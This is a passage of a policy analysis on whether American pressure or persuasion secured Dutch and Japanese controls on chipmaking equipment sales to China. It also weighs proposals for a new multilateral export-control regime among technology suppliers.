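Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. Five date from 2022 or later, and they involve many of the same governments, which remember how the previous negotiation went. Narrow controls are also the cheapest for allies and the easiest to adopt under existing law, so it is hard to tell which of these advantages produced agreement. American officials may also ask for a control only when they think an ally might accept it. The AI chip case is the least useful because the United States mostly wanted help from countries that buy chips and had no competing chips to withhold from China.

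### Pressure or persuasion?

The MATCH Act's sponsors think allies need a deadline and a penalty. Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the consensus with allies is narrow and fragile, and will survive only if Washington keeps the controls selective and avoids using U.S. law against allied companies.

The supercomputer arrangement is the clearest case for persuasion. Japan wanted tighter limits than the United States did in the 1990s, so American pressure cannot explain its caution. Pressure failed most clearly over the Siberian pipeline, when European companies delivered equipment despite American penalties.

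But failed threats are easier to find than successful ones. Peez points out that the best sanction, for the country threatening it, is one it never has to impose. An ally that gives in quietly has good reason to describe the decision as its own, so the public record probably understates how often pressure works. Vaughan and Feng (2022) write in *Washington’s Multilateral Export Control Impasse* that even the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines followed American lobbying. The threat of the foreign direct product rule may also have contributed to the January 2023 understanding.

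Allies' behaviour when pressure eases is a better test. The Netherlands and Japan received unconditional exemptions from the American rule in December 2024. Both announced further controls the next month, and neither has repealed its earlier ones. Fear of the rule is therefore unlikely to fully explain their controls, although Washington could still have withdrawn the exemptions. The controls have also lasted without an international organisation to hold the coalition together, which counts against applying Drezner's findings to chipmaking equipment.

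Persuasion has also had limits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that officials in the second Trump administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from maintaining their machines at Chinese factories. ASML was still servicing machines there in late 2026.

Pressure can probably tip the decision of a government that already accepts much of the security argument and faces a modest cost. There is no good example of pressure alone producing lasting agreement to an expensive control. The MATCH Act would make the penalty for refusing more certain, but allies that agreed would give up far more business than they did in 2023. The Dutch government's response so far suggests that the lost business, together with its objection to an American deadline, matters more to it than the penalty.

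### A new regime of technology suppliers

In *COCOM's daughter?*, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed a more permanent arrangement. They wrote it in the months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when American allies had changed their export control laws to restrict ordinary commercial goods as well as military ones. They thought this cooperation would fade unless governments wrote it into law. They wanted a core group of "techno-democracies" to form a new regime alongside the existing regimes, whose decisions Russia could block.

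Members would choose controls together. They could adopt controls that Russia was blocking elsewhere and others that the existing regimes do not cover, such as measures against China's military use of civilian technology. Wolf and Weinstein ruled out using the regime just to protect domestic industries, but admitted that it would be hard to distinguish security policy from trade policy.

To join, a government would need the legal power to restrict listed goods, named buyers and particular uses in specific countries, including China. Few allies had such powers outside their new rules on Russia and Belarus. Members would also have to hire more technical experts, align their licensing decisions and coordinate enforcement. In return they would face fewer restrictions on trade with each other, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to exports from their countries.

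Wolf and Weinstein expected that trying to do all this at once would fail. They suggested that willing governments first put their existing agreement on Russia into a common document, then draw up a charter and quickly adopt one new control. For that control, they proposed a shared rule on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes, because many allies already had some version of it. Wolf (2023) made the case again to a Senate committee in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, a month after the understanding with the Netherlands and Japan.

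Vaughan and Feng, then graduate students at Johns Hopkins University, replied that China's place in world trade would make a new CoCom hard to sustain. Many allies depend on Chinese customers and see China as less of a direct threat than the Soviet Union was. Vaughan and Feng expected a new regime to have less support and weaker restrictions than CoCom. They also shared the industry's concern about lost research revenue.

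Vaughan and Feng's article appeared a week after the October 2022 rules. Little more than three months later, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington, so dependence on China did not prevent every agreement. Kilcrease calls it a significant milestone for countries to adopt joint controls in peacetime, outside any regime, over a concern specific to China, but also a single tactical victory. The allies' controls were narrower than the American ones, as Vaughan and Feng's argument would predict, and no new regime followed. Their objection is therefore strong against a broad embargo but weaker against a small group of countries controlling a few machines.

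Research on sanctions offers some support for keeping the group small. *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (Cato Unbound, 2014) argues that smaller organisations, such as the European Union, should be better than the United Nations at getting their members to cooperate. But size is only a partial explanation, since Weber and Schneider found that differences in members' trade ties held the EU back.

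Salazar (2024), writing for the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, prefers to keep the existing regimes as the foundation and improve coordination among like-minded suppliers. The regimes still let rival countries discuss technical questions. Salazar also wants more diplomacy with non-members so that they accept export controls as legitimate. This approach would spare allies a public choice between Washington and Beijing, but it would not oblige them to align their licensing decisions.

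Wolf and Weinstein proposed a regime that would exempt members from most American extraterritorial controls after they acquired new legal powers and agreed to align their licensing. Washington has already given up part of that incentive, because the December 2024 rule exempted 33 countries from most of its equipment controls without requiring either step. The MATCH Act would make those exemptions conditional, but American officials would decide which controls an ally had to adopt and whether it had done enough.
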